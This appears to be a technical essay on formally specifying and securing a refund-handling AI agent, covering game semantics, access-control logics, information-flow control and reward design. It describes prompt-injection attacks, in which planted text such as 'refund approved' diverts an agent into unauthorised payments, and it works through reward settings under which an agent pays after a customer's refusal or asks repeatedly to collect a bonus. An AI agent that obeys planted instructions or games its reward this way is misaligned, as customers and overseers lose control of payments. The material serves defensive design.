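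⋃ₙ ⋂_δ ↓(run, read, n, write(2n + δ), ok, done) = { empty play; run, read }

Here δ ranges over −1, 0 and 1, and ↓s is the set containing the play s and its prefixes. The intersection contains nothing after the first read, so a program that reads 5 and writes 500 meets this specification.

### Angelic and demonic choice

Koenig and Shao take their remedy from the refinement calculus, a method for developing programs from specifications that goes back to Ralph-Johan Back's 1978 thesis. A program C₂ refines C₁, written C₁ ⊑ C₂, if C₂ keeps every guarantee that C₁ gives. A typical guarantee is "if x is odd at the start, x is even at the end". The calculus has two operators that leave a choice open:

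- In C₁ ⊓ C₂, a demon picks which program runs, so the user can rely only on guarantees that both programs give.
- In C₁ ⊔ C₂, an angel picks whichever program the user needs, so the user can rely on any guarantee that either program gives.

These descriptions take the viewpoint of someone using a finished program. The operators look different to the person building it. An implementation meets C₁ ⊓ C₂ if it meets C₁ or C₂, so demonic choice gives the agent freedom. It meets C₁ ⊔ C₂ only if it meets both, as if the environment could demand either one, so angelic choice belongs to the environment. "Demonic" still makes sense from the user's viewpoint, since the user has to accept whatever the agent decides.

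Mamouras (2016), in *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism*, reverses these roles. The program makes the angelic choices and outside influences, such as user input, make the demonic ones, because he wants to compute a winning strategy for the program. This changes what refinement means, because refinement removes demonic choices and adds angelic ones. For Koenig and Shao, a refined agent has settled more of its own decisions and can handle more from its customers. With Mamouras's roles, the same step would take options away from the customer and give new ones to the program. He reports this as a known difficulty, since the designer can't control the outside world and the program's options are fixed in advance.

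An ordering that treats the two sides' choices in opposite ways is called alternating refinement, a term from a 1998 paper by Rajeev Alur and colleagues. Koenig and Shao's ordering generalises it.

### Strategy specifications

Koenig and Shao define a strategy specification as a set of acceptable strategies. The set must be closed under refinement, so if it contains a strategy σ, it also contains every strategy that includes all of σ's plays. A specification T refines S if S accepts every strategy that T accepts. The two kinds of choice then become union and intersection. S ⊓ T accepts a strategy if S or T accepts it, and S ⊔ T accepts it if both do.

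Let s(n, δ) be the play `run, read, n, write(2n + δ), ok, done`. The specification that the intersection failed to express is

⊔ₙ ⊓_δ s(n, δ) = { σ | for every n there is a δ in {−1, 0, 1} such that s(n, δ) ∈ σ }

The environment picks n and the program picks δ. A program that always writes 2n passes, and so does one that writes 2n + 1 when n is odd and 2n − 1 when n is even, because δ may depend on n. A deterministic program that writes 500 when it reads 5 fails, and so does one that reads the cell and then stops.

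This construction is called the free completely distributive completion of the set of plays. "Completion" means that it adds every combination of the two choices, including infinite ones. "Completely distributive" means that one can exchange the order of nested choices by turning the inner one into a rule. For example, "for every n there is a δ" is the same requirement as "there is a rule f that supplies a δ = f(n) for every n". Any specification, however deeply its choices nest, therefore amounts to a list of complete plans from which the system may pick one. "Free" means that two combinations are equal only if their equality follows from these laws and the prefix order on plays.

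### The refund rule

Take a customer who asks for the amount once before answering. For each sum a, three plays matter:

- N(a): `refund, confirm, amount?, a, no, done`
- R(a): `refund, confirm, amount?, a, yes, done`
- P(a): `refund, confirm, amount?, a, yes, pay(a), ok, done`

In N(a) the customer declines, in R(a) the customer approves but the agent refuses to pay, and in P(a) the agent pays. The typical refund is P(20). The shop's rule becomes

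⊓ₐ ( N(a) ⊔ ( R(a) ⊓ P(a) ) )

A strategy σ meets the specification if there is a sum a such that σ contains N(a) and either R(a) or P(a). The outer ⊓ lets the agent name any sum. The ⊔ is the customer's choice between no and yes, and the agent must have a proper reply to both. The inner ⊓ lets the agent refuse or pay after a yes. If it pays, it must pay the sum it named, because the only play with a payment uses the same a for the disclosure and the payment. If an agent names 20, hears yes and pays 200, its strategy fails because it contains neither R(20) nor P(20).

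The shop can turn permission to pay into a duty to pay by deleting R(a), which leaves ⊓ₐ (N(a) ⊔ P(a)). If it also fixes the sum at 20, it gets N(20) ⊔ P(20). Each version refines the one before, so an agent that meets the last meets all three. Composition preserves this order, so if the shop replaces an agent with one that meets a stricter specification, whatever it has proved about the whole system from the old specification still holds.

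The new rule also closes two loopholes in the shop's original wording. A deterministic agent whose strategy contains P(20) says "done" after the payment service's ok, so it can't pay a second time. An agent that never replies has a strategy that contains none of the plays, so it fails the rule.

A different gap remains. The three plays cover only customers who ask once, and an agent that pays 200 after a second "amount?" would pass. The shop can add the number of questions as another choice for the customer. Let N(a, k), R(a, k) and P(a, k) be the same plays with "amount?, a" repeated k times:

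⊓ₐ ⊔ₖ ( N(a, k) ⊔ ( R(a, k) ⊓ P(a, k) ) ), with k = 1, 2, 3, ...

This rejects any agent that behaves well for some number of questions, however many, and then misbehaves. No finite set of tests can reject all such agents. For customers who answer "confirm" at once, the shop adds `refund, confirm, yes, done` and `refund, confirm, no, done`, both with ⊔.

With infinite choices, a specification can also impose a duty without a deadline. Suppose the agent may ask a reluctant customer to reconsider as often as it likes, but must eventually accept a refusal. The shop can write this as a demonic choice over the number of requests, where each number has a play that ends in "done". An agent that keeps asking forever contains none of these plays, so it does not meet the specification. If the shop instead listed the permitted plays and their prefixes, this agent would pass, because every finite stretch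 of its requests is a prefix of some permitted play. Koenig and Shao describe the same problem for a process that picks a number n and then performs an action n times.

The order of the choices need not follow the order of the moves, so a specification can compare different conversations. Suppose customers can open a request in English or in Spanish. If ⊓ₐ is outside the choice of language, the agent must name the same sum in both, but if ⊓ₐ is inside, it may name 30 in English and 20 in Spanish. A rule that checks plays one at a time cannot enforce equal treatment. It would have to accept an agent that offers 20 in both languages and one that offers 30 in both, so it would accept all four combinations of language and sum, and therefore also an agent that offers 30 in English and 20 in Spanish.

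Strategy specifications are limited too, because they can't express a pure prohibition. Removing plays from a strategy could never make it break the shop's original rule, but closure under refinement means that adding plays to an acceptable strategy never makes it unacceptable. A specification that accepts the strategy with no plays therefore accepts every strategy. The shop can permit refusal, which has its own move, but it can't permit silence and still forbid a wrong payment unless it also checks the plays themselves.

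The same closure causes a problem for agents that sample their replies. An agent that sometimes pays 20 and sometimes pays 200 contains the play P(20), so with a suitable reply to "no" it would meet the specification. Koenig and Shao attribute such extra plays to an unobserved choice by the environment, which is wrong for a language model. It is better to treat the language model as a demonic choice among deterministic strategies, one for each possible outcome of its random draws. It then meets the specification only if every one of those strategies does. This standard is strict, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of paying 200 counts as a failure, and the game model cannot express a tolerable probability.

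### A queue on a ring buffer

Koenig and Shao developed strategy specifications for certified abstraction layers, a way of verifying large systems piece by piece. A layer is code with two interfaces. The underlay specifies the operations the code may call, and the overlay specifies the operations it provides. The layer is certified if somebody has proved that the code meets the overlay when it runs on anything that meets the underlay.

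Their example is a queue with room for N items. The overlay has two operations. "enq(v)" adds v at the back, and "deq" removes and returns the item at the front. The underlay is a ring buffer, which has an array of N slots and two counters, c₁ and c₂. Code can read a slot with "get" or write one with "set". The calls "inc1" and "inc2" advance a counter and return its old value, and a counter that reaches N starts again at 0. The layer needs one line of code for each operation:

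- enq(v): i ← inc2; set(i, v)
- deq: i ← inc1; get(i)

Suppose the shop keeps waiting refund requests in such a queue, with N = 3:

| Call on the queue | Calls on the buffer | Slots 0, 1, 2 | c₁, c₂ | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | –, –, – | 0, 0 | empty |
| enq(Ann) | inc2 returns 0; set(0, Ann) | Ann, –, – | 0, 1 | Ann |
| enq(Ben) | inc2 returns 1; set(1, Ben) | Ann, Ben, – | 0, 2 | Ann, Ben |
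| deq returns Ann | inc1 returns 0; get(0) | Ann, Ben, – | 1, 2 | Ben |
| enq(Cleo) | inc2 returns 2; set(2, Cleo) | Ann, Ben, Cleo | 1, 0 | Ben, Cleo |
| enq(Dan) | inc2 returns 0; set(0, Dan) | Dan, Ben, Cleo | 1, 1 | Ben, Cleo, Dan |

The proof needs a relation R between queues and buffer states. Oliveira Vale, Melliès and colleagues (2022), in *Layered and Object-Based Game Semantics*, write it as follows, where f is the array and q is the queue. The relation holds if either

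- c₁ ≤ c₂ < N and q consists of the slots from c₁ up to c₂ − 1, or
- c₂ ≤ c₁ < N and q consists of the slots from c₁ to the end of the array, followed by those from 0 up to c₂ − 1.

One then checks each operation. Suppose q and (f, c₁, c₂) are related, and the overlay gives the result v and the new queue q′. The code must also return v and leave the buffer in a state related to q′.

When the counters are equal, both conditions apply, so the last buffer in the table represents both a full queue and an empty one, and the code can't tell which it has. The proof still holds because the overlay leaves "enq" on a full queue and "deq" on an empty one undefined, so an implementation may do anything in those cases. If a caller takes an item from an empty queue and gets a request that somebody has already handled, the caller is at fault and the layer is still correct.

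Koenig and Shao turn R into a strategy specification that translates between the two interfaces using both kinds of choice. The caller picks which queue a given buffer state represents. For example, when the counters are equal, the queue could be full or empty. The implementation picks which buffer state represents the resulting queue, since a queue containing only Ben could store him in any of the three slots. They prove that the code is correct exactly when, running on the buffer, it refines the translated queue specification.

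The relation also does not cover old data. After Ann leaves the queue, her request stays in slot 0 until Dan's overwrites it. A shop with a rule about deleting customer data would have to add that rule to the interface.

### From a kernel to open components

Layers stack because the overlay of one can be the underlay of the next. Ronghui Gu and colleagues used such a stack to verify the operating system kernel CertiKOS in 2015. According to Oliveira Vale and colleagues, the first version had 37 layers of C and assembly code, including memory managers, thread and process managers and handlers for page faults. Later versions added several processor cores, device drivers and proofs about information flow. Verifying a layer requires only the specification of the layer below, not its code.

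The first kernel proofs came before the game model. Koenig and Shao show that strategy specifications can represent the layers, their interfaces and the relations between them in one setting, so that proofs about a kernel could be combined with proofs about other software. This is good evidence that the approach can describe real systems, but it doesn't show that anyone has verified a kernel by writing strategy specifications from the start.

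The next step was *CompCertO* (Koenig and Shao, 2021), which extends CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, to program components that call code from elsewhere. In one example, a function squares 3 by calling a multiplication function. In C, the play is `sqr(3), mult(3, 3), 9, 9`. In assembly, the processor registers represent the call to `sqr`, with one pointing to its code and another holding the 3. The correctness theorem relates the two kinds of play through a convention that records how each call and return in C appears in the registers.

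In Koenig and Shao's 2020 layers, the moves carried the internal state, so a client calling "deq" would see the entire queue. Oliveira Vale and colleagues wanted to avoid this, so their 2022 model specifies an object only by the sequences of calls and returns it can produce, an idea from earlier work by Uday Reddy. A memory cell, for instance, is an object whose "get" returns the value of the latest "set", or 0 if there has been none. An interface is a strategy for producing such sequences, and a layer turns sequences of underlay calls into sequences of overlay calls. The model also allows nondeterministic interfaces. For programs that share data, it treats two sequences as equal if they differ only in the order of independent operations, and the paper uses this to describe a ticket lock, which serves threads in the order they drew their numbers. Specifications without internal state suit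 AI agents well, since a designer can observe a language model's messages but can't list its internal states in any useful form.

Zhang, Koenig and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Compositional Verification and Certified Compilation with a Three-Dimensional Refinement Algebra*, combine proofs across the modules of a program, across levels of abstraction, and across separate parts of the system's memory. They formalised their framework in the proof assistant Coq. In their motivating example, an assembly program prints a scrambled message and a C program unscrambles it into "hello, world!", using the same C library. A person can check this by hand, but a formal proof has to cover two languages, the compiler and the way the operating system connects the programs. Zhang and colleagues know of no earlier framework that could handle it. They also rebuild certified abstraction layers without modifying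 the compiler, and prove that a compiler can safely erase the "private" labels from variables in an extended version of C.

In this framework the strategies are deterministic again, and the angelic and demonic choices move into refinement conventions, which relate moves at one level of detail to moves at another. The freedom to write a value within 1 of 2n would also become a convention, relating the specified write to any of three actual writes. The refund agent could use a convention to relate pay(20) in its specification to the message its software sends the payment service, which contains an account number, a currency and an amount of 2,000 cents. This is possible because a payment order has a fixed format, unlike an email asking an employee to pay by hand.

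### Tasks as games that a machine must win

Japaridze's computability logic also separates the two sides' choices, but it specifies a task as a game that the machine must win whatever the environment does. *Fundamentals of computability logic 2020* (Japaridze, 2019) defines a game as a set of legal positions and a rule that determines the winner of every legal run, finite or infinite. Whoever makes the first illegal move loses. Koenig notes that his games, by contrast, have no winning condition.

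Japaridze uses the same two symbols as Koenig and Shao but the other way round, so that ⊓ is the environment's choice and ⊔ the machine's. The task of computing x + 1 is

⊓x ⊔y (y = x + 1)

The environment picks x, the machine picks y, and the machine wins if the equation is true. Writing a value within 1 of 2x is just as short: ⊓x ⊔y (2x − 1 ≤ y ≤ 2x + 1). A simple version of the refund rule, in which the agent opens by naming the sum, would be

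⊔a ( ⊤ ⊓ ( ⊤ ⊔ ⊔n (n = a) ) )

where ⊤ is a game that the machine has already won. The agent names a sum a. If the customer declines, the agent has nothing left to do. If the customer approves, the agent may refuse, or it may pay some n and win only if n = a. A player who fails to make a choice that is theirs loses, so an agent can't satisfy this rule by staying silent, and it isn't at fault if the customer never answers.

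These games have no fixed order of moves. If A is the task of serving Ann and B is the task of serving Ben, then in A ∧ B the agent must succeed at both. Unlike in alternating games, it can respond to Ann's message by writing to Ben. The environment can also move at any time and at any speed, as customers do when they send messages.

Proofs in the logic can also produce solutions. Japaridze (2026), in *Do not throw out the baby*, surveys systems of arithmetic in which formulas stand for tasks. In the system CLA4, every theorem describes a task that a machine can solve in polynomial time, and a program can extract the solution from the proof. The formula for deciding whether a number is prime is a theorem. Nobody knows whether the formula for finding a number's factors is also a theorem. If it were, the extracted algorithm would break much of modern cryptography. Ideally, an agent designer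 could prove a specification and receive an agent that meets it. But these tasks are about numbers, and a shop has no comparable axioms for what its customers mean.

Winning conditions apply to one run at a time, so they can't express the rule about English and Spanish customers. They also require nothing of the agent after the environment makes an illegal move. If the shop makes it illegal to ask "amount?" twice, an agent that responds to the second question by paying 200 still wins. Strategy specifications have the same weakness for plays they don't cover. A designer who expects customers to misbehave should therefore make the misbehaviour legal and specify a response to it.

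### The distance to an AI agent

People wrote all the code in these examples in languages with a precise meaning, and all of it is tiny except CertiKOS and CompCert. The queue proof requires stating how two counters and an array represent a queue. Nobody knows how to write the corresponding relation between a language model's internal activations and, for example, the last sum it disclosed. Even if a machine wrote the proofs, someone would still have to decide what the interfaces and rules should be.

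The components can exchange only data such as numbers and text. Koenig and Shao accept this first-order limit because they want to connect low-level components, each of which may be as complex inside as its language allows. The refund agent fits this limit if "confirm" includes the sum, because it then receives "refund" and calls confirm(20) and pay(20) without passing a function. If "amount?" were separate, the agent would have to offer it as an operation that the customer can call while "confirm" is open. Koenig and Shao's second model allows such calls, but nothing in the interface would stop a customer from asking at other times. An agent that hands another agent a tool to use doesn't fit the first-order limit. The 2025 framework also lacks concurrency and can only approximate two connected programs by running one after the other.

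These limits matter less if the shop verifies the software around the model rather than the model. It could put a small layer between the agent and the payment service. The layer stores the sum the customer last approved. When the agent orders pay(n), the layer compares n with the stored sum. If they match, it erases the sum and passes the order on. Otherwise it refuses. The layer is about as complex as the queue. A proof that it works correctly would hold for every agent that uses it, including one that samples its replies, as long as the agent has no other way to pay and the customer's yes reaches the layer directly. The layer can enforce only the rules on what the agent may do. It can block a payment of 200, but it can't make the agent answer Ann's question or order the payment of 20 that the shop owes her.

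## Can a game say on whose authority an agent acts?

A layer that checks payments against the customer's approval is reliable only if the approval on record came from the customer. Suppose the refund agent retrieves a document from the customer's file that contains the sentence "refund approved". The agent might treat that sentence as the customer's approval, but it isn't. Whether an agent may act often depends on who asked for the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system must determine "whose authority is exercised" and for what task, as well as which credential the agent uses. The refund game can't yet express whose authority the agent acts on, because it treats the customer, the payment service and whoever wrote the document as one side.

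### Reasoning about who says what

Logics of access control have an operator for this purpose. A principal is a person, organisation or machine that can make statements, and "A says s" means that principal A asserts or supports s. The standard example comes from Garg and Abadi, in *A Modal Deconstruction of Access Control Logics*. An administrator and a user called Bob have a file, and "delete" stands for the proposition that the file should be deleted. The policy and Bob's request are:

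1. (admin says delete) → delete
2. admin says ((Bob says delete) → delete)
3. Bob says delete

Line 1 makes the administrator's word sufficient. In line 2, the administrator trusts Bob to decide. The derivation needs two rules of the logic:

- **Unit:** s → (A says s)
- **Consequence:** (A says (s → t)) → ((A says s) → (A says t))

It then takes four steps:

4. admin says (Bob says delete), from line 3 by unit.
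5. (admin says (Bob says delete)) → (admin says delete), from line 2 by consequence.
6. admin says delete, from lines 4 and 5.
7. delete, from lines 1 and 6.

Unit makes every principal support every truth, which looks odd but is harmless because the converse is not a rule. Bob can say "delete" when the file should stay, and without line 2 his request does not lead to deletion.

For the refund agent, the shop replaces the administrator, Ann replaces Bob, and pay(20) replaces "delete". If the only statement supporting the payment is from the document's author, unit still yields "shop says (author says pay(20))". But line 2 applies only to statements by Ann, so the derivation stops there.

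The shop probably shouldn't take Ann's word for the amount either. Garg and Abadi allow compound principals, where (A ∧ B) says s means that A and B both say s. The shop can require (Ann ∧ orders) says pay(20), where "orders" is the database that records what Ann paid.

Compound principals also help if Ann delegates her approvals to an agent. In the simplest form of delegation, Ann says that the agent speaks for her, and everything it says then counts as said by Ann, which is more than she needs. The formula `(agent ⊃ Ann) says pay(20)` lets the agent speak for her only on that payment and its consequences.

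### Levels of trust in a game

Abramsky and Jagadeesan (2014), in *Game Semantics for Access Control*, give each move m a security level lev(m). The levels form an ordered set in which any two levels ℓ and ℓ′ have a least upper bound, ℓ ⊔ ℓ′. By their convention, more trusted levels are lower, so trusted ≤ untrusted. Every move except an opening one has a justifier j(m), the earlier move that made it possible, and the players must obey one new rule:

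lev(m) ≤ lev(j(m))

A move must therefore be at least as trusted as the move that justifies it. Suppose the payment service checks an order by asking the agent the trusted question "authorised?". In response, the agent can ask Ann to confirm, if the designer has made that exchange trusted too, but it cannot open the document, because that move is untrusted. If a customer opens with an untrusted question about the returns policy, the agent can consult both Ann and the document.

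The game for "ℓ says A" has the same moves and plays as A, but raises the level of each move m from lev(m) to lev(m) ⊔ ℓ. The logic's unit rule holds because the copycat strategy, which only forwards messages, can legally turn A into "ℓ says A". Copycat generally can't turn "ℓ says A" back into A, because it would have to respond to a trusted question by asking a less trusted one, which the level rule forbids. The consequence rule holds because "ℓ says (A ⊸ B)" is the same game as "(ℓ says A) ⊸ (ℓ says B)".

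### Non-interference

A non-interference theorem guarantees that one part of a system has no influence on another. In words, a conclusion at one level of trust can't make essential use of a statement from a less trusted level. To state this in symbols, let Level(A) be the set of levels of A's opening moves, and define two relations:

- A ▷ B means that ℓ ≤ ℓ′ fails for every ℓ in Level(A) and every ℓ′ in Level(B).
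- A ↛ B means that, for every game C, no strategy on (A ⊗ C) ⊸ B ever moves in A.

The theorem is that A ↛ B if and only if A ▷ B. Here A could be the document, B the authorisation of a payment, and C everything else the agent can use.

To prove this, suppose A ▷ B and some strategy moves in A. Its first move m there is an opening move of A, so some opening move m′ of B must justify it. The level rule then requires lev(m) ≤ lev(m′), which contradicts A ▷ B. Conversely, if some opening moves m of A and m′ of B satisfy lev(m) ≤ lev(m′), a strategy can move in A by answering m′ with m.

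The designer can compute the levels from the interface alone, because the argument holds however the program is written. This is useful when the component is a language model that nobody can read line by line.

Garg and Pfenning, in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic*, instead give a syntactic proof of their version by induction on derivations, checking that each inference rule preserves the property. Abramsky and Jagadeesan point out that a system with different rules needs a new induction. Their own theorem applies to any calculus that the games can model, although someone still has to show that a term using an assumption corresponds to a strategy that moves in that assumption. Kavvos (2018) also takes a semantic approach, but uses sets equipped with relations that encode which values an observer can't tell apart.

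The administrator example shows a problem with that last step. Abramsky and Jagadeesan work through the example in the logic but don't play it as a game. In the game for line 1, the first move is a question about the deletion, and the next should be a question about the administrator's statement. If that statement has a less trusted level than the deletion, the level rule forbids the second move, so Bob's request can never have any effect. The game permits the derivation only if the designer trusts both Bob and the administrator at the level that deletion requires. Abramsky and Jagadeesan also state a corollary that no derivation in a small calculus can use a less trusted assumption. The corollary seems to need a condition excluding policies like line 1, since the seven-line derivation does use Bob's statement.

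Garg and Pfenning's theorem has such a condition. If a principal appears nowhere in the policy or the conclusion, and the policy contains no assumption about all principals at once, then adding that principal's statements doesn't change whether the conclusion can be proved. The refund policy names the shop, Ann and the order database, but not the document's author, so nothing the author wrote can help prove pay(20).

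Memory creates another gap. The theorem applies to B only if all of B's opening moves are out of A's reach. Suppose one agent handles both untrusted questions and trusted payment requests. It may open the document to answer a question about returns, remember the words "refund approved", and rely on them when a payment request arrives. Every move obeys the level rule, because an untrusted question justified opening the document. A language model that rereads its transcript can do this, but a history-free strategy can't, because its replies depend only on the latest move.

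### Information-flow control for language-model agents

Recent work on agents deals with memory by labelling the transcript itself. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Data derived from several sources gets the least upper bound of their labels, so one untrusted document makes the whole conversation untrusted. Software outside the model then enforces two policies:

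- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and its arguments are trusted.
- The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

In the game, levels belong to moves and restrict what the agent may consult. Here labels travel with the data, so the agent may consult anything but might then lose the right to act. If the refund agent reads the document, it can no longer pay Ann, even if she has said yes.

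To reduce this problem, Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES. It stores untrusted results in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names. A separate model without tools can read a variable and store its answer in another. The agent can then have an untrusted email summarised and send the summary to a colleague, because the decision to send it did not depend on the email's contents.

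Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack tasks, in which text planted in the agent's data is meant to divert it. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either, after they excluded cases that the benchmark had misjudged or the policies allowed. They had labelled as untrusted every data field that an attack in the benchmark targets. This result is therefore good evidence that enforcement works, but not that a shop would label its own data correctly.

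The checks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where many tools can safely run on untrusted data and the variables mostly hinder the agent. A stronger model, o1, handles the variables better. Many of the remaining failures in banking are intentional, because the tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

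### When untrusted data has to count

The main objection to non-interference is that it forbids useful work, as those banking tasks illustrate. A refund agent should be able to read a customer's complaint and start a return if the item arrived broken, but strict non-interference does not let the complaint influence any trusted action.

The same problem arises with secrets. Costa and colleagues estimate that full non-interference would essentially prohibit any tool call with public effects once the agent has read secret data. FIDES therefore guarantees less. It blocks direct flows of secret data, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. For example, if the agent contacts the fraud team only about flagged customers, anyone who sees those calls learns which customers are flagged.

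The usual reply is to allow exceptions and make them explicit. Declassification relabels secret data as public, for example when the agent reads out the last four digits of a card. Endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted. FIDES lets a policy base this decision on how much information the data can carry. For example, the separate model could read the complaint and choose among "broken", "wrong size" and "other". A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, here about 1.6, which leaves little room for planted instructions.

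But a small amount of information can still do a lot of damage. The answer to "Did the customer approve?" is a single bit, and a yes releases the money. A policy that endorses any yes-or-no answer would let the agent extract an approval from the document. The shop should endorse the reason for a return, but never an approval.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, make each endorsement a visible command in a small programming language for agents. Without endorsements, they prove non-interference for every program in the language, including programs that sample replies from a language model. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in data that an observer may not see, and let μ and ν be the observer's probabilities for each result. The theorem implies that

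Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2

where Δ is the statistical distance between the two distributions and d is the probability that a run never finishes. If the agent always finishes, μ and ν are equal, so changing the document can't change the probability of any trusted payment. Endorsement gives up this guarantee for trust, but the proof shows that secrets remain protected. The computer-checked proofs cover the interpreter that calls the model.

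On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues' agent, using the model Qwen3.7-plus, completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without it. The sample is small, but some of the tasks are impossible without endorsement. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues think information-flow control cannot prevent this, because the user had effectively given the file authority over the payment.

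An exception should therefore specify more than the type of data. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes how researchers classify declassification policies by what they release, who may release it, where and when. Endorsement policies can be classified the same way. For example, the shop could let its own software endorse one of three reasons for a return, but only when opening a return and before any payment. Timing matters because an agent that has already read the complaint might be persuaded to endorse too much. Garby and colleagues' agent writes its endorsements into its plan before it sees any untrusted data.

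A system can ask someone with the necessary authority instead of endorsing the data. *Flowsh* (2026) sends policy violations to an approval step, while *APPA* (2026) offers the agent policy-guided ways to recover from a blocked action. In APPA's tests, agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their work, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. The refund game already allows this kind of request: if the only sign of approval is a sentence in a document, the agent can send Ann confirm(20) and wait.

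Frequent requests can make people approve without reading, and the system must also verify that an approval came from Ann. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect several people, found no control shown to reliably keep invalid approvals from leading to consequential actions. The logic doesn't verify who sent an approval, since it takes "Ann says pay(20)" as given. The shop has to do that by other means, such as a login or a secret name known only to Ann's session.

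## How does this compare with specifying an agent by reward?

A strategy specification gives the shop a range of acceptable ways for its agent to behave. Designers in reinforcement learning usually describe what they want with a numerical reward instead, which the agent receives after each action. Training pushes the agent to collect as much reward as possible. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of such a reward. If Sutton is right, the shop only needs a good reward function.

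### Rewards and policies

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ, s₀). S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, and s₀ is the starting state. T gives the probability of each next state after an action, and R gives the reward. The discount γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π chooses an action in each state, and its value is

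V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + ... ]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action.

A reward therefore ranks policies, whereas a strategy specification accepts or rejects strategies without ranking the acceptable ones. The ranking also depends on how often customers do each thing, because the calculation includes T. A strategy specification requires a proper reply to every customer move it covers, however rare the move is.

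### Setting the fine

Suppose the shop tries to enforce its approval rule with a reward. A completed refund is worth v, asking for approval costs 1 because it delays the customer, and customers approve with probability 0.7. The shop fines the agent c for a payment without approval. Ignoring the discount, the agent can expect:

- 0.7v − 1 if it asks and pays only after a yes;
- v − c if it pays without asking.

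Asking is better only if the fine c is greater than 0.3v + 1, where v is the value of the refund. This threshold is 4 for a refund worth 10 and 31 for a refund worth 100. A fine of 20 therefore makes the agent ask about the small refund but not the large one, where approval matters more.

This assumes that an agent that asks will respect the answer. If it can also pay after a no, doing so earns v − c, while closing the request earns nothing, so the fine has to exceed v:

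| Worth of the refund | Fine that makes asking and obeying better than not asking | Fine that makes the agent obey a no |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | more than 4 | more than 10 |
| 100 | more than 31 | more than 100 |

With a fine of 5 and a refund worth 10, the best policy is to ask everybody and then pay regardless of the answer. It earns 7.5 on average, compared with 6 for obeying.

A very large fine causes the opposite problem, because the agent may refuse to pay even approved refunds. Suppose 1 in 100 apparent approvals turns out to be invalid, and the shop fines those payments too. Paying after a yes then earns v − 0.01c on average, so if c is above 1,000, the agent stops paying refunds worth 10. But a refund worth 5,000 needs a fine above 1,500 to make the agent ask, so no flat fine works for both. A fine of twice the refund's worth would work for both, at any approval rate. But the shop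 would have to know everything that makes a payment attractive to the agent, and recalculate whenever somebody adds another incentive, such as a bonus for fast service. The strategy specification for the same rule contains no such numbers.

Rewarding the agent for asking is no easier. If each "confirm" brings a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1, the agent gains by asking the same customer again and again. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a classic result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the optimal behaviour unchanged only if it is a difference of potentials between states, so that an agent returning to a state loses any bonus it gained since leaving. That prevents endless asking, but such a bonus can't make the agent ask if skipping the question was already optimal.

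### Constraints, filters and strict priorities

An engineer might reply that nobody should use a fine for this. The shop could instead filter the agent's payments with the small payment layer described earlier, and then it would have no fine to set. The agent would choose between asking, which earns 0.7v − 1, and closing the request, which earns 0, so it would ask whenever v is above about 1.43.

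Using a filter to block payments is good engineering, but it means the rule is no longer part of the reward. Somebody has to specify which payments the filter blocks, and in doing so they specify which plays are acceptable. Reward only guides the agent's choice among the remaining actions.

Constrained optimisation involves a similar concession. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping that of another within a limit. If the limit on unapproved payments is zero, the best agent asks and obeys. Suppose the shop instead allows them in 10% of requests to leave room for mistakes. With v = 10 and no fine, the best policy uses this allowance deliberately, asking everybody and ignoring a third of the refusals, which raises the average reward from 6 to 7.

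Bowling and colleagues show that such objectives can violate independence, a standard axiom of rational choice. Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C. In the refund example, suppose agent A always obeys and earns 6, while agent B ignores two thirds of the refusals and earns 8 but makes unapproved payments in 20% of requests. A is better because B exceeds the 10% limit. Suppose agent C closes every request at once and earns nothing. A coin flip between A and C earns 3 on average, while one between B and C earns 4 with unapproved payments in 10% of requests, which the limit allows. The coin flip with B is therefore better even though A is better than B, so no single reward can represent these preferences.

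Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a more general result about goals that combine several rewards. A single Markov reward can rank all policies as such a goal does only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the rewards. Constrained objectives are not, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the constraint.

The shop could instead give safety strict priority. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs every possible gain. This breaks another standard axiom, continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. They prove that such preferences need a reward with two components. The agent first compares the probabilities of avoiding the bad outcome, and compares expected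 rewards only if those probabilities are equal.

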